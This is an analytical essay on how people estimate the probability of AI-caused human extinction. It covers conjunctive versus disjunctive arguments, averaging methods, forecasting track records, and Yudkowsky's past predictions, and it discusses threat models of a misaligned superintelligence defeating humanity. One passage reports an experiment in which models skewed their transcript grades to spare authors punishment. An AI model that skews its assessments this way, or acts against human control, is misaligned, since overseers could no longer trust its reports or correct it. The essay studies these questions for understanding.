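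The word "fallacy" does some harm, as another commenter noted, because readers can use it to dismiss an argument for having stages without finding a mistake in it. The multiplication rule is a theorem, so if the answer is wrong, either at least one input is wrong or the list omits a way the outcome could happen.

In the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith also conceded that there were real questions about the fallacy, but argued that leaving a claim whole can hide how many things it requires. Somebody who says "AI will probably kill us" is assuming that the systems will be built, that they will have dangerous aims and that nobody will stop them. A reader can't tell from a single number whether the speaker considered all three. As an example of a claim that needs breaking up, Carlsmith's reply to Soares offered the prediction that next New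 Year's Day a person will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them. He thought the skill was to find whatever drives several steps at once and make it a separate premise.

Soares accepted that some arguments do need every premise to be true, but he objected that the result can depend on how many premises the argument is split into. Someone who is unsure of everything and gives each premise 50% gets 12.5% with three premises and about 1.5% with six, despite knowing the same amount in both cases. Carlsmith's three-premise version again gave about 5%, but he had adjusted his figures to be consistent, so this was not an independent check.

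The superforecasters' fivefold gap is better evidence, since they gave both kinds of answer. It fits Yudkowsky's diagnosis, but it also fits the opposite one, that people multiply sensibly and then find 0.2% too small to write down as an overall judgment. Even when every individual is consistent, multiplying the median estimates for each step can give a different result from the median overall estimate. Suppose three people give two steps 20% and 90%, 30% and 30%, and 90% and 20%. The median for each step is 30%, which multiplies to 9%, but the median overall estimate is 18%, because two of the three people's answers multiply to that.

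### Bates's model and the choice of average

The estimates so far reduce the uncertainty about each step to one number before multiplying. Alex Bates thought this was a mistake. He wrote *Dissolving AI Risk* for an essay competition in which the FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker, offered prizes for arguments that would change its own estimates of AI risk. *Dissolving AI Risk* makes a statistical argument and claims no new insight about AI. It argues that properly accounting for uncertainty, as is routine in cost-effectiveness modelling, makes low-risk worlds more likely than people had believed.

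Bates surveyed people in the community about a chain of steps like Carlsmith's. He then generated many "synthetic" forecasts by picking one surveyed answer for each step and multiplying them. A single very low answer makes the whole product small, so the results bunch near zero, with a long tail of higher estimates. The risk is below 1% in about 33% of the forecasts and above 35% in under 8%.

Bates combined these forecasts by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gave 1.6%. The arithmetic mean of the same forecasts is 9.65%, so whether the result is reassuring or alarming depends almost entirely on which average is used.

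The arithmetic mean of two forecasts, 1% and 49%, is 25%. The geometric mean of odds first converts each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), which gives about 0.010 and 0.961. The square root of their product is about 0.099, which converts back to a probability of about 9%. A forecast near zero lowers this average much more than it lowers the arithmetic mean.

The sharpest objection in the comments on the essay used a bet. Suppose a gambler thinks the probability of an event is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The gambler can win $80 if the event happens and lose $20 if it does not. Over many such bets, the event happens 25% of the time and the average gain is $5. A gambler who used the geometric mean would estimate the probability at 9%, expect to lose $11 and decline a profitable bet.

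Bates had a respectable reason for using the geometric mean of odds. There are theoretical and empirical arguments for pooling forecasts this way when several equally well-informed people disagree, and other commenters accepted it as a default. But each of his synthetic forecasts combines one person's view of timelines with another's view of alignment and a third's view of what happens next, so none of them is any one person's forecast. If they stand for ways the world might be, as his talk of low-risk worlds suggests, then the probability of catastrophe is their arithmetic mean, 9.65%, which is close to what the Fund already believed. Even that figure may be too low, because mixing answers from different people breaks any link between the steps, the same problem that made 0.25 too low in the two-step example.

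Bates told his critics that he preferred the geometric mean only weakly and was mainly interested in the whole distribution. He argued against planning around an average because it may not describe any actual case. If a third of possible worlds carry almost no risk, perhaps donors should first find out which kind of world they are in.

That is good advice if the worlds differ in ways people can discover. Otherwise, the distribution depends on how one describes the uncertainty. A commenter imagined drawing a ball from an urn, with a 10% chance that it is dangerous. One could say that the probability of danger is equally likely to be 9.9% or 10.1%, that it is equally likely to be 19% or 1%, or that it has a 10% chance of being 99.1% and a 90% chance of being 0.1%. The arithmetic mean is 10% in all three cases, but the geometric mean of the odds gives 10%, about 4.6% and about 0.3%.

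The method of averaging can still change a forecast substantially. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists eleven claims, any one of which would mean that doom is not coming. Multiplying the author's probabilities that each claim is false gives 42.22%. The author then averages this with the superforecasters' 0.88% for an AI catastrophe by 2050, giving the superforecasters a weight of 60%, and gets 17.42%. The author notes that the averaging could be done logarithmically. Averaging the log odds with the same inputs and weights gives about 4.9%. A year earlier the author's estimate was 3.38%, although the product of the eleven steps was already about 37.5%. The author acknowledges that most of the rise came from dropping the previous year's method of adjusting the product.

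### When any one failure is enough

Everyone so far has treated catastrophe as the outcome that requires many steps. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, thought this framing might bias everyone's risk estimates downwards. He proposed asking instead how humanity reaches a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Soares went much further in that direction in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (posted as So8res, 2022), putting the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%.

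An argument is conjunctive if its conclusion depends on several things all being true, and disjunctive if any one of them is enough. Soares lists more than a dozen things that have to go right. There must be some way of using early AI to make the world safe, and a leading organisation must know of it and have time to carry it out. Researchers must foresee every lethal technical problem. Managers must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones under pressure, and nobody can leak the technology. If ten such conditions were independent and each had an 80% chance of being met, the chance of meeting them all would be about 11%.

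This is Silver's calculation in the opposite direction, and it has the same weakness. Correlation between the steps makes it more likely that all of them succeed, which raises the risk in Carlsmith's chain and the chance of survival in Soares's. Soares raises this objection himself and grants that the chance of survival is higher than the product. He answers that the common factor is human competence, and that it is low. His evidence is the American government's handling of COVID-19, when it banned private testing and confiscated protective equipment that states had bought. He says his argument would fail if humanity became far more competent about AI than it seems to be about everything else. His 90% therefore depends less on the long list than on his judgment of human competence, which is easier to dispute than a dozen separate judgments.

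A commenter called titotal found a step missing. Soares takes it as nearly certain that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity, and does not list this as a premise. It is also possible that AI systems will do things nobody wants without those things killing everyone. Written out, the structure is this:

P(catastrophe) = P(built) × P(alignment fails, if built) × P(the AI wins, if alignment fails)

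Soares's list bears almost entirely on the middle term. That term cannot exceed 1 however many ways of failing he adds, so if the other two were 90% and 50%, the total could not exceed 45%. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied to titotal by arguing that the last term is close to 1 because human intelligence is so poor. His best example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed some 2,500 years of human thought about Go after about 72 hours of playing against itself. He called this a strong hint, not a proof. It may be a weaker hint than he thinks, because a program can play Go millions of times under fixed rules but cannot practise overpowering a civilisation in the same way.

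Yudkowsky and Soares made the case at length in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The title assumes that superintelligence is built, which sets the first term to 1, so the book has to show that the other two are high. They argue that developers train AI systems without being able to choose exactly what goals the systems will have. Their favourite comparison is with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced people who use contraception. A superintelligence with similarly accidental goals, they argue, would have reason to kill people, either because they were in its way or because their bodies contained useful material, and it would be clever enough to do so.

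The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* rightly says that the only question that matters in reviewing a claim like this one is whether it is correct. Kraus (2025) names the difficulty in his title, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. If three things must all be true, a combined probability of 95% requires an average of about 98% on each, which is a lot to assign to an unsettled question. At 80% each, the combined probability is 51%. A commenter on Soares's review of Carlsmith had made a similar point about whether training gives a system the goals that it rewards. The commenter found the worrying arguments plausible, but thought nobody should be sure of disaster on the basis of a question that informed people cannot settle.

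Changing Lanes' *Book Review* disputes one link in particular, the premise that a capable AI must come to want things, which the reviewer thinks the book never establishes. When republishing the review, the reviewer added evidence for the premise. Anthropic had asked models to grade transcripts. They gave positive grades about 74% of the time when told that a negative grade would get the transcript's author "punished", but only 3% of the time when told that a positive grade would. The models steered towards an outcome that the task did not call for, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that capable AIs will come to want things. But that outcome was sparing someone punishment, so the result gives less support to the idea that what such systems want will be alien to us.

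The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog went through the book's case step by step and reached an estimate of 2.6%. He multiplied a 90% chance that superintelligence is built, a 30% chance that ordinary training leaves it dangerously misaligned, a 30% chance that researchers then fail to fix that, a 40% chance that humanity doesn't shut it down after a near miss, and an 80% chance that it can kill or disempower everyone. He rejects the comparison with evolution because evolution never tried to make humans care about reproduction itself, whereas developers deliberately train for friendly behaviour in many settings and can punish unfriendly behaviour.

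Max Harms of MIRI replied in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that this was another case of the multiple-stage fallacy, because it multiplied correlated failures as if they were independent. Bentham's Bulldog had said that each of his probabilities was conditional on the earlier escapes having failed, so in principle he had already allowed for correlation. But he gives ordinary training a 70% chance of working, then gives researchers the same 70% chance of solving alignment if it fails, even though that failure ought to be evidence that the problem is hard. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the problem is hard and each approach fails 90% of the time, and a three-in-four chance that it is easy and each fails 10% of the time. Ordinary training then fails 30% of the time, as he says, but once it has failed, the researchers fail 70% of the time. His total rises from 2.6% to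 about 6%.

So Harms's criticism matters, and it more than doubles the estimate, but the result is still far below the book's. Reaching the book's estimate requires believing that the world is almost certainly a hard one, and no rule for combining probabilities can establish that claim about AI. The two men agree more about the implications. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that even 2.6% makes the situation dire and wants the world to do much more about it, and Harms credits him with getting "the most important part right".

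## Whether human extinction by AI can be given a usable probability

However people combine the steps to a catastrophe, somebody has to supply a probability for each one. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody has good enough grounds for doing so. They object to governments acting on the figures, but not to academics forecasting extinction or companies using such forecasts privately, and they see nothing wrong in principle with giving a probability to a one-off event.

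Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to p(doom) is partly political. A government that restricted the open release of AI models would burden everyone who benefits from them, and it would owe those people an explanation they could assess, which a forecaster's say-so does not provide. If two strangers announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for the evidence before doing anything. Narayanan and Kapoor think people have not asked for the evidence behind p(doom) because they assume that a number came from a method.

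### Frequencies, models and judgement

Car insurers justify their probabilities with past accident rates among similar drivers. The answer depends on which drivers they count as similar (the reference class), but Narayanan and Kapoor reckon that this choice might shift it by only 20% or so. Choosing a reference class is harder for political events. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock has noted that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. For human extinction by AI, people have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. These provide little evidence about whether developers will build superintelligence or lose control of it, which is where most of the uncertainty lies.

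A good model can make up for a lack of observed frequencies. Nobody has watched an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and end agriculture. There is no comparable model for AI. Researchers have tried to estimate how much computation human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but the comparison is unreliable, and the amount of computation has no bearing on whether people would stay in control.

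Even excellent data may not yield a usable probability of extinction. The death tolls of more than 13,000 catalogued terrorist attacks follow a regular statistical curve. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal extends that curve to the whole human population and gets a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism in 50 years. titotal advises against taking this figure seriously, because the data cover three orders of magnitude in death toll and the extrapolation covers seven more. A slight downward bend in the curve would make the estimate a thousand times smaller.

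The remaining basis for a probability is skilled judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it is a separate basis, since a hunch still has to come from past cases or some theory, and calling it a judgement only excuses the forecaster from explaining it. They look at the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with measured records of unusually accurate forecasts) spent months trying to persuade one another. The experts' median probability for extinction by AI before 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them gave 1% or less. The written rationales contained ordinary speculation, such as the idea that an AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and kill everyone by accident.

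This objection also applies to Carlsmith's six premises, because the probability he assigns to each is a judgement too, but by setting out the premises he gives part of the explanation that was asked for.

### What a track record can show

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record can't justify trusting a forecaster's unexplained estimates of rare risks, because no record could reveal whether the forecaster exaggerates them. They imagine a forecaster, F, who always gives the true probability of an event, and another, G, who does the same but never goes below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one event in a hundred, and G's average Brier score is worse by 0.01³/3, or about one three-millionth. Luck moves the score on a single forecast by a few tenths, so they calculate that F would need around a trillion forecasts to have a 95% chance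 of outscoring G.

That figure depends on the stated but undiscussed assumption that F and G forecast different events. If both answer the same questions, chance affects their scores equally wherever their forecasts agree, and the trillion falls to roughly 100,000, of which about 1,000 would concern events below 1%. Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. Someone who gives 1% to a thousand independent events, each with a true probability of one in a million, expects about ten of them to happen and will almost certainly see none. So the claim that nobody could ever detect such a forecaster is too strong, although a tournament would need questions about a great many rare events.

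Their other objection, that skill at judging small, familiar risks may not carry over to AI extinction, still holds. A brilliant election forecaster would not persuade anyone that aliens were coming, because skill at predicting elections has no obvious connection with that claim. Organisers can instead reward forecasters for predicting one another's answers, a method called reciprocal scoring that worked well for forecasting the effects of Covid policies. But Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that where evidence is thin, forecasters will start from the last published median.

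Narayanan and Kapoor also think that the published figures are probably too high. People who believe that AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people in the safety community can signal commitment to the cause by giving a high p(doom). Forecasting as a hobby also overlaps with effective altruism. These suspicions are reasonable, but a further argument about scoring is weaker. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for giving 0% to something that happens is unlimited, and Narayanan and Kapoor infer that an unsure forecaster should report the top of their range. But they note in a footnote that the score rewards reporting the mean. A forecaster who considers 0.01% and 1% equally likely to be correct should report about 0.5%, which is also the figure to use when placing a bet.

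They don't discuss reasons the risk might be underestimated, because they hold that the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict freedom. That rule is defensible for legislators, but it doesn't help someone estimate how large the risk is. Anyone making that estimate would also need to consider the biases toward underestimation that titotal lists, such as the tendency to assume that the future will resemble the present and to avoid frightening information.

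### The case for stating a number anyway

Molly Hickman, then a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied that people make claims about the future whether or not they attach numbers to them. Words are a poor substitute for numbers, since 23 NATO officers differed widely in what they understood by phrases such as "probably" and "little chance". Narayanan and Kapoor make forecasts too. They write that restricting AI development is likely to *increase* existential risk, and Hickman asks by how much. A reader of their essay asked how anyone could be confident of that if the risk is too uncertain to estimate.

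Hickman mainly argues that probabilities make forecasters accountable. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, commentators wrote that it would not, or probably would not. The Metaculus community gave an invasion 34% in mid-December, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, thirteen days before it happened. Readers could see opinion shifting and check afterwards who had been right. Hickman wants to judge AI forecasters the same way, and to put less trust in people who call AI hype if its progress keeps surprising them.

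But a forecast of extinction cannot be settled within about a year, as the Ukraine question could, so Hickman's accountability has to come from shorter-term questions about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor favour such questions, but they disagree with her about how much a good record of forecasting AI progress should count when judging someone's forecasts of extinction. The weak link between people's timelines and their estimates of danger suggests that it should not count for much.

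Numbers can also expose inconsistent beliefs, as one of Hickman's examples does unintentionally. She describes a sceptic who puts extinction by AI at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. If the attack happened, the sceptic would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand. But a 1% chance of an attack that would justify that estimate implies a current extinction risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's figure. Nobody could have found this mistake if the sceptic had said only "very unlikely" and "more worried".

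Scott Alexander has often defended probabilities for one-off events. In *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), he points to Samotsvety, a team of successful and well-calibrated forecasters. He argues that an oil trader who relied on their 17% for a presidential impeachment would do better than one who picked numbers at random, and he sees no reason to deny that 17% is the chance of the event. This is a good answer to people who think such numbers are meaningless, but Narayanan and Kapoor do not think that and say they largely agree with him. Samotsvety's 17% is useful because of the team's record on similar questions, and no such record exists for extinction.

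Alexander grants that probabilities about AI are "more lightly held" than others. He still thinks a number is the best way to express a lightly held opinion, and adds that someone with no knowledge should say 50%. But that figure depends on how the person divides the future. Someone who knows nothing could divide it into extinction and survival and give each 50%, or into extinction, disempowerment and neither, and give each a third. Alexander himself ridicules people who list a hundred possible futures and conclude that each has a 1% chance. He argues more convincingly that nobody is this ignorant, because everyone knows that most technologies do not destroy the world.

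### Whether uncertainty is reassuring

The economist Tyler Cowen had argued that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels, that nobody can foresee the effects of AI, and that society should go ahead with it. Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023) that if astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching, people would have no idea what was going to happen, but it would be strange to conclude that they had nothing to worry about. *Enlightened Concerns of Tomorrow* makes a similar reply to Pinker, who had treated the huge spread in estimates of unlikely disasters as a reason to set them aside.

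A confident argument that the risk of human extinction by AI is tiny has to be extremely reliable, because a modest chance that the argument contains a mistake can add more risk than the argument itself allows for. Someone who trusts an estimate of 10% and an estimate of one in a million equally should put the risk at about 5%. Even someone who gives the low estimate nine times as much weight should put it at about 1%.

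Still, it matters where the 10% came from. titotal imagines asking a friend, Ed, for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. Ed knows little about volcanoes, thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't, and says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so Ed's humility has led him to an answer about 700 times too high. His mistake is to treat ignorance as a reason to give any event at least a 5% chance. If survey respondents arrive at 5% or 10% for extinction in the same way, averaging their answers with a sceptic's won't remove the mistake.

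### A range in place of a point

Robbins (2026) reports in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* that Pinker dismissed Alexander's odds as "moods with decimal points". This is a little unfair, since Pinker also reports that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI anywhere between one in five and one in three. But a person could give such a range as their official estimate and say that the evidence supports nothing more exact.

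In what philosophers and statisticians call imprecise probability, a person's belief is a set of probabilities that all fit the evidence, with a lowest and a highest member. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if some event happens. A person whose credence is exactly 5% will buy it for anything under $5 and sell it for anything over $5. A person whose range is 0.1% to 10% will buy it for less than 10 cents, sell it for more than $10, and not trade at prices in between.

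Giving a probability as a range can show how much someone knows. In one of Alexander's examples, a fair coin and a coin with an unknown bias both get a 50% chance of heads. With ranges, the fair coin stays at 50%, while the other might get 0% to 100%. Alexander thinks ranges are unnecessary because a probability describes the balance between outcomes, and anyone curious about the evidence behind it can ask. The two coins also differ in how new evidence changes their probabilities. After five heads in a row, the fair coin is still at 50%, but the other is at six in seven, or about 86%, if every bias was equally likely at the start. A single number can therefore preserve the information in a range if people also say what would change their estimate.

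The larger effect is on decisions. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is between 0.1% and 10%, and a policy would cut that risk by a tenth. The policy is then worth between 0.01% and 1% of the loss from a catastrophe. If it costs 0.2% of that loss, it is worthwhile only if the risk is above 2%. Someone who puts the risk at 3% should therefore support the policy, and someone who puts it at 1% should oppose it, but someone who can only give the whole range cannot yet tell which to do.

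Governments that have only a range of probabilities need a further rule to decide whether to adopt a policy. A cautious rule compares worst cases. If the expected loss could be as high as 10% without the policy and 9.2% with it, the policy should be adopted under this rule. Another rule accepts a policy only if it does more good than harm at every probability in the range, and this policy fails at the lowest. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice is close to the second rule. They want governments to choose policies that suit a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible, which in practice rules out any policy that fails at the lowest estimate. A reader who challenged them asked whether policies should not also be good if the risk is high, a test that doing little would fail.

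Ranges also have drawbacks. A forecaster who says "0.1% to 10%" is very hard to prove wrong, so much of Hickman's accountability is lost. Evidence also doesn't necessarily narrow a range. News ten times as likely in a doomed world as in a safe one would move this range to about 1% to 53%, and would leave a range of 0% to 100% unchanged. I would guess that a range is a more honest way to report many people's opinions about AI than a single figure, but ranges only postpone the argument about policy.

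### The record of failed prophecies

Some critics believe that earlier predictions of the end of civilisation do provide a reference class. The political scientist John Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, begins with warnings after the First World War that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. In 1979 the scholar Hans Morgenthau declared that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a nuclear war. The computer scientist Ben Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, adds Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb*, which predicted that food would run out in the 1970s, and *The Limits to Growth*, which backed similar fears with a computer simulation called World3. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) has a similar list that includes pollution and global warming. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* concludes most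 bluntly that AI is the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no reference class fits AI extinction, the class of failed doom predictions does not fit either, and critics cannot use both arguments. A list of failed predictions also leaves out warnings that came true and warnings that people acted on. Mueller quotes a *New York Times* editorial to the effect that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. If that explains why nuclear war did not happen, some of the alarm may have been useful.

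Past extinction forecasts are also hard to learn from, because anyone alive to check them will find that they all failed, however dangerous the past was. Suppose humanity has faced five technologies, and each had a 50% chance of killing everyone, or each had a 1% chance. The chance of surviving all five is about 3% in the first case and 95% in the second. Philosophers disagree about whether survival is ordinary evidence, which raises the odds of the safer history by a factor of about 30, or no evidence at all, because only survivors can ask the question.

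Most of the forecasters on Mueller's and Recht's lists were not predicting extinction, so this does not excuse their errors. Torres (2026), in *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral*, writes that for nearly all of Western history virtually everyone thought humanity indestructible. Many people would have survived a famine in the 1970s or another European war to see the prediction come true. The failure of those predictions is therefore evidence that intelligent people overpredict disaster, especially when they extrapolate an exponential trend.

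The record of failed catastrophe predictions is stronger evidence against certainty than against a forecast of 10%. If ten independent disasters each had a 10% chance of happening, none would happen about 35% of the time. Mueller complains that if humanity is still here in ten years, AI alarmists will be able to claim that they were "90 percent right". They will, because survival would be only 1.11 times as likely under a forecast of 0.1% as under one of 10%. The same problem arises with any low probability, whether or not the forecaster is being evasive. Morgenthau's forecast did not allow for this defence, and neither does the claim that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone.

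AI also belongs to other reference classes. Alexander notes that none of the hundred or so major inventions since the start of agriculture has wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk near 0%. He then counts about a dozen cases in which a more intelligent species replaced its predecessor, which suggests a risk near 100%. Laplace's standard rule for small samples adds one to the number of times an event occurred and two to the number of trials, then divides the first by the second. It gives about 1% for the inventions, 93% for the species, and 8% for ten failed prophecies, which is close to the forecasts that the critics want to discredit.

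None of these figures is very reliable. Those species probably didn't all wipe out the ones before them, and no invention on the other list could make plans. Rationalists call this exchange of convenient precedents "reference class tennis". Choosing between the classes requires judging whether future AI will be more like a tool or a rival, which is the question the base rate was supposed to help answer.

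### Quoting the number in public

After Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% in September 2026, several writers objected to his stating it publicly. *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Jake Gold, 2026) argues that most people will take a percentage from the head of alignment science at Anthropic for an expert estimate. Epidemiologists in the pandemic could study earlier outbreaks and biological mechanisms that others had tested, but nobody has comparable evidence for AI extinction. Gold also points out that Hubinger finished college in 2019. Shendruk similarly complains that the 10% sounds scientific and gives authority to a wild claim.

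*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) partly answers the point about youth and narrow experience. It cites the latest AI Impacts survey, in which over half of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Hubinger's number is therefore not unusual in his field, although he is predicting a narrower outcome by a much earlier date. But Gold's main point is that no field has shown that it can predict such an event, and the survey cannot refute this because the researchers who answered it have not shown that they can either.

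Gold wants people to explain how things could go wrong without giving a number. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise praise the bluntness of the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk, though they otherwise reject it. But a bare "could" is compatible with almost any probability, whereas Hubinger's figure at least ruled out the low ones. Hubinger could have answered much of Gold's objection by adding that his figure was a personal judgement not based on a model.

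Recht worries that numbers can harm democratic debate. He borrows the phrase "technologies of hubris" from Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and policy, who applies it to risk assessments, cost-benefit analyses and forecasts that are supposed to control uncertainty by quantifying it. Once experts have turned a decision into a technical matter, the people it affects lose their say, even when the disagreement is about values. Recht also cites Daniel Sarewitz, who argues that science is bad at settling political disputes because scientists who want to disagree can always call for another study.

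This criticism suits some forecasts better than others. Recht has in mind charts and simulations, whose authority comes from their apparent rigour. Hubinger's 10% had no simulation behind it, and the public reaction was hardly deferential. A newspaper columnist in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) wondered whether to bother with a pension, having also moved the deadline forward by six years. Jasanoff's worry would become more serious if a government restricted AI on the strength of such a figure, and there it coincides with Narayanan and Kapoor's. (Recht has a further objection, that AI forecasts describe what the companies plan to do.)

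In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) objects that people exchange these estimates without asking what they are for. Forecasts can serve as small talk, attract attention or build a reputation. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, did well by advertising his successes. A forecast can also help with a decision, but accuracy alone does not make it useful. Harford describes a mainframe manufacturer that carefully projected world demand for computing power. The projection may have been perfectly accurate, but the company had not asked whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles.

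A p(doom) is also a poor guide to policy. Two people who agree on 10% may disagree about whether to halt development, fund research or strengthen defences against pandemics, because the figure does not measure how much any of these would help. People can even disagree about whether a given figure is optimistic. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider about a thousand times too high for the label.

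A decision needs an estimate of the *change* in risk that an action would bring. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) reasons this way about joining the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. He says he does not know how worried he ought to be, but he writes that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million.

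Gowers does not use a p(doom), but he assumes his 0.1% figure, and his conclusion hardly depends on it. If the figure were a hundred times smaller, the expected number of lives saved would still be 80,000. Narayanan and Kapoor compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. The change in risk may also be harder to estimate than the risk itself. Another reader of their essay pointed out that one can compare deflecting an asteroid with leaving it alone. There is no such baseline for AI, because companies already try to make their systems controllable so that they can sell them.

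## Predictions and warnings that can now be checked

Nobody can yet check a forecast of extinction, but the people who make such forecasts have also made other predictions, some of them more than 25 years ago. Yudkowsky has the longest record. In April 2022 he published an essay that treated death by AI as almost certain and advised people to "die with dignity". Two months later Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, responded with *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). He called Yudkowsky's record "at best fairly mixed" and thought it showed a tendency to hold dramatic views too confidently. He concluded that Yudkowsky's estimates deserve no more weight than those of other smart people who have studied the subject for a long time.

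Garfinkel gave six examples. He called them cherry-picked, said that a fuller review would be more favorable to Yudkowsky, and gave about a 50% chance that he would later want to correct something. Two are failed predictions that had specific dates. How one judges the other four depends much more on what one thinks of Yudkowsky's arguments.

### Nanotechnology and the first plan to build AI

As a young man, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to destroy the world. He meant the machines described by the engineer Eric Drexler, which would build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. Garfinkel quotes a 1999 essay in which Yudkowsky guessed that this technology would arrive "no later than 2010". In a January 1999 mailing-list post, *Re: Major Technologies*, Yudkowsky, then 19, argued that nuclear deterrence would fail against nanotechnology because nations would gain too much by striking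 first, and concluded that "the world will blow up".

Yudkowsky was more careful about dates in *The Plan to Singularity* (1999). He gave a 95% chance that nanotechnology would arrive between 2002 and 2020 if progress continued at its current rate, with 2012 as the midpoint. He moved the midpoint to 2010 or earlier because of recent breakthroughs and investment. Drexler's machines still do not exist in December 2026, an outcome the forecast gave less than a 5% chance. This was a bad miss, though even a calibrated forecaster will occasionally have one like it.

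The second half of the prediction, that nanotechnology would lead to a devastating war, remains untested because the technology never arrived. Yudkowsky's forecast about AI also depends on the technology arriving, so he could be wrong about the date but right about the consequence, or vice versa.

The nanotechnology forecast also shaped what Yudkowsky did. He wrote that "to avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology", which meant building a self-improving AI by 2010, or preferably by 2005. He did not think humanity could be picky about what kind of superintelligence it got. According to his later views, this was about the most dangerous advice anyone could have given. Overestimating one catastrophe led him to recommend hurrying towards another. People tend to forget that false alarms can do this kind of harm when they call an exaggerated warning the safe mistake.

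Garfinkel's second example is the Singularity Institute's own AI project. In 2001 the institute's "best guess" was that its AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010", though the same passage called this only a guess that depended heavily on funding. *The Plan to Singularity* gave 2010 as a target, the date by which AI had to arrive to beat nanotechnology, and 2020 as Yudkowsky's forecast if nobody made a special effort. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* includes a 1996 essay of his with a calculation that pointed to 2021.

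As a forecast of general AI progress, 2020 was too early, but it looks less foolish now than when Garfinkel wrote. Models can now finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, although people still supervise them and no AI has taken charge of its own development. Someone who in 1999 expected AI to transform the world around 2020 was closer to right than someone who expected no such change this century.

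Yudkowsky was much less accurate about his own contribution. The institute planned to write its AI in a new programming language called Flare. The language's documentation said that "Flare is really good" and promised solutions to problems that no other language could realistically solve. Flare contributed nothing to today's AI. In 1999 Yudkowsky had thought that building an AI would take a whole industry, because a mind was too complex for any one project with realistic funding. After the institute opened in July 2000, he added a note saying that a private team might manage with fewer resources because he now understood the problem better. His earlier view has held up better. He also predicted that "we'll look back on that in five years and laugh our heads off", so he had some idea that his views might not last.

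### The debate with Robin Hanson

In 2008, Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson on their shared blog about "foom", a leap in which an AI improves itself, becomes better at improving itself, and within weeks or hours is far more capable than anything else in the world. Yudkowsky again imagined a small team making the breakthrough, with programmers who take some new insights down to a basement, work on them for a while and produce an AI that can rewrite its own code. He called this "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he had borrowed. Byrnes recalls in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that such scenarios were common in discussions of AI risk a decade or two ago.

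Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about which parts of the past to learn from. Hanson looked at economic growth, which he thought had sped up suddenly and lastingly only three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. The gains had spread more widely in the later cases, so he expected many competing projects to share the gains from AI, rather than one project to overtake everyone. Yudkowsky looked at how efficiently a process searches for good designs. Evolution needs hundreds of generations to accomplish anything, while a programmer can design a complicated machine in an afternoon, and Yudkowsky thought an AI redesigning itself would be another such jump. Hanson objected that nobody had tested these concepts on other problems.

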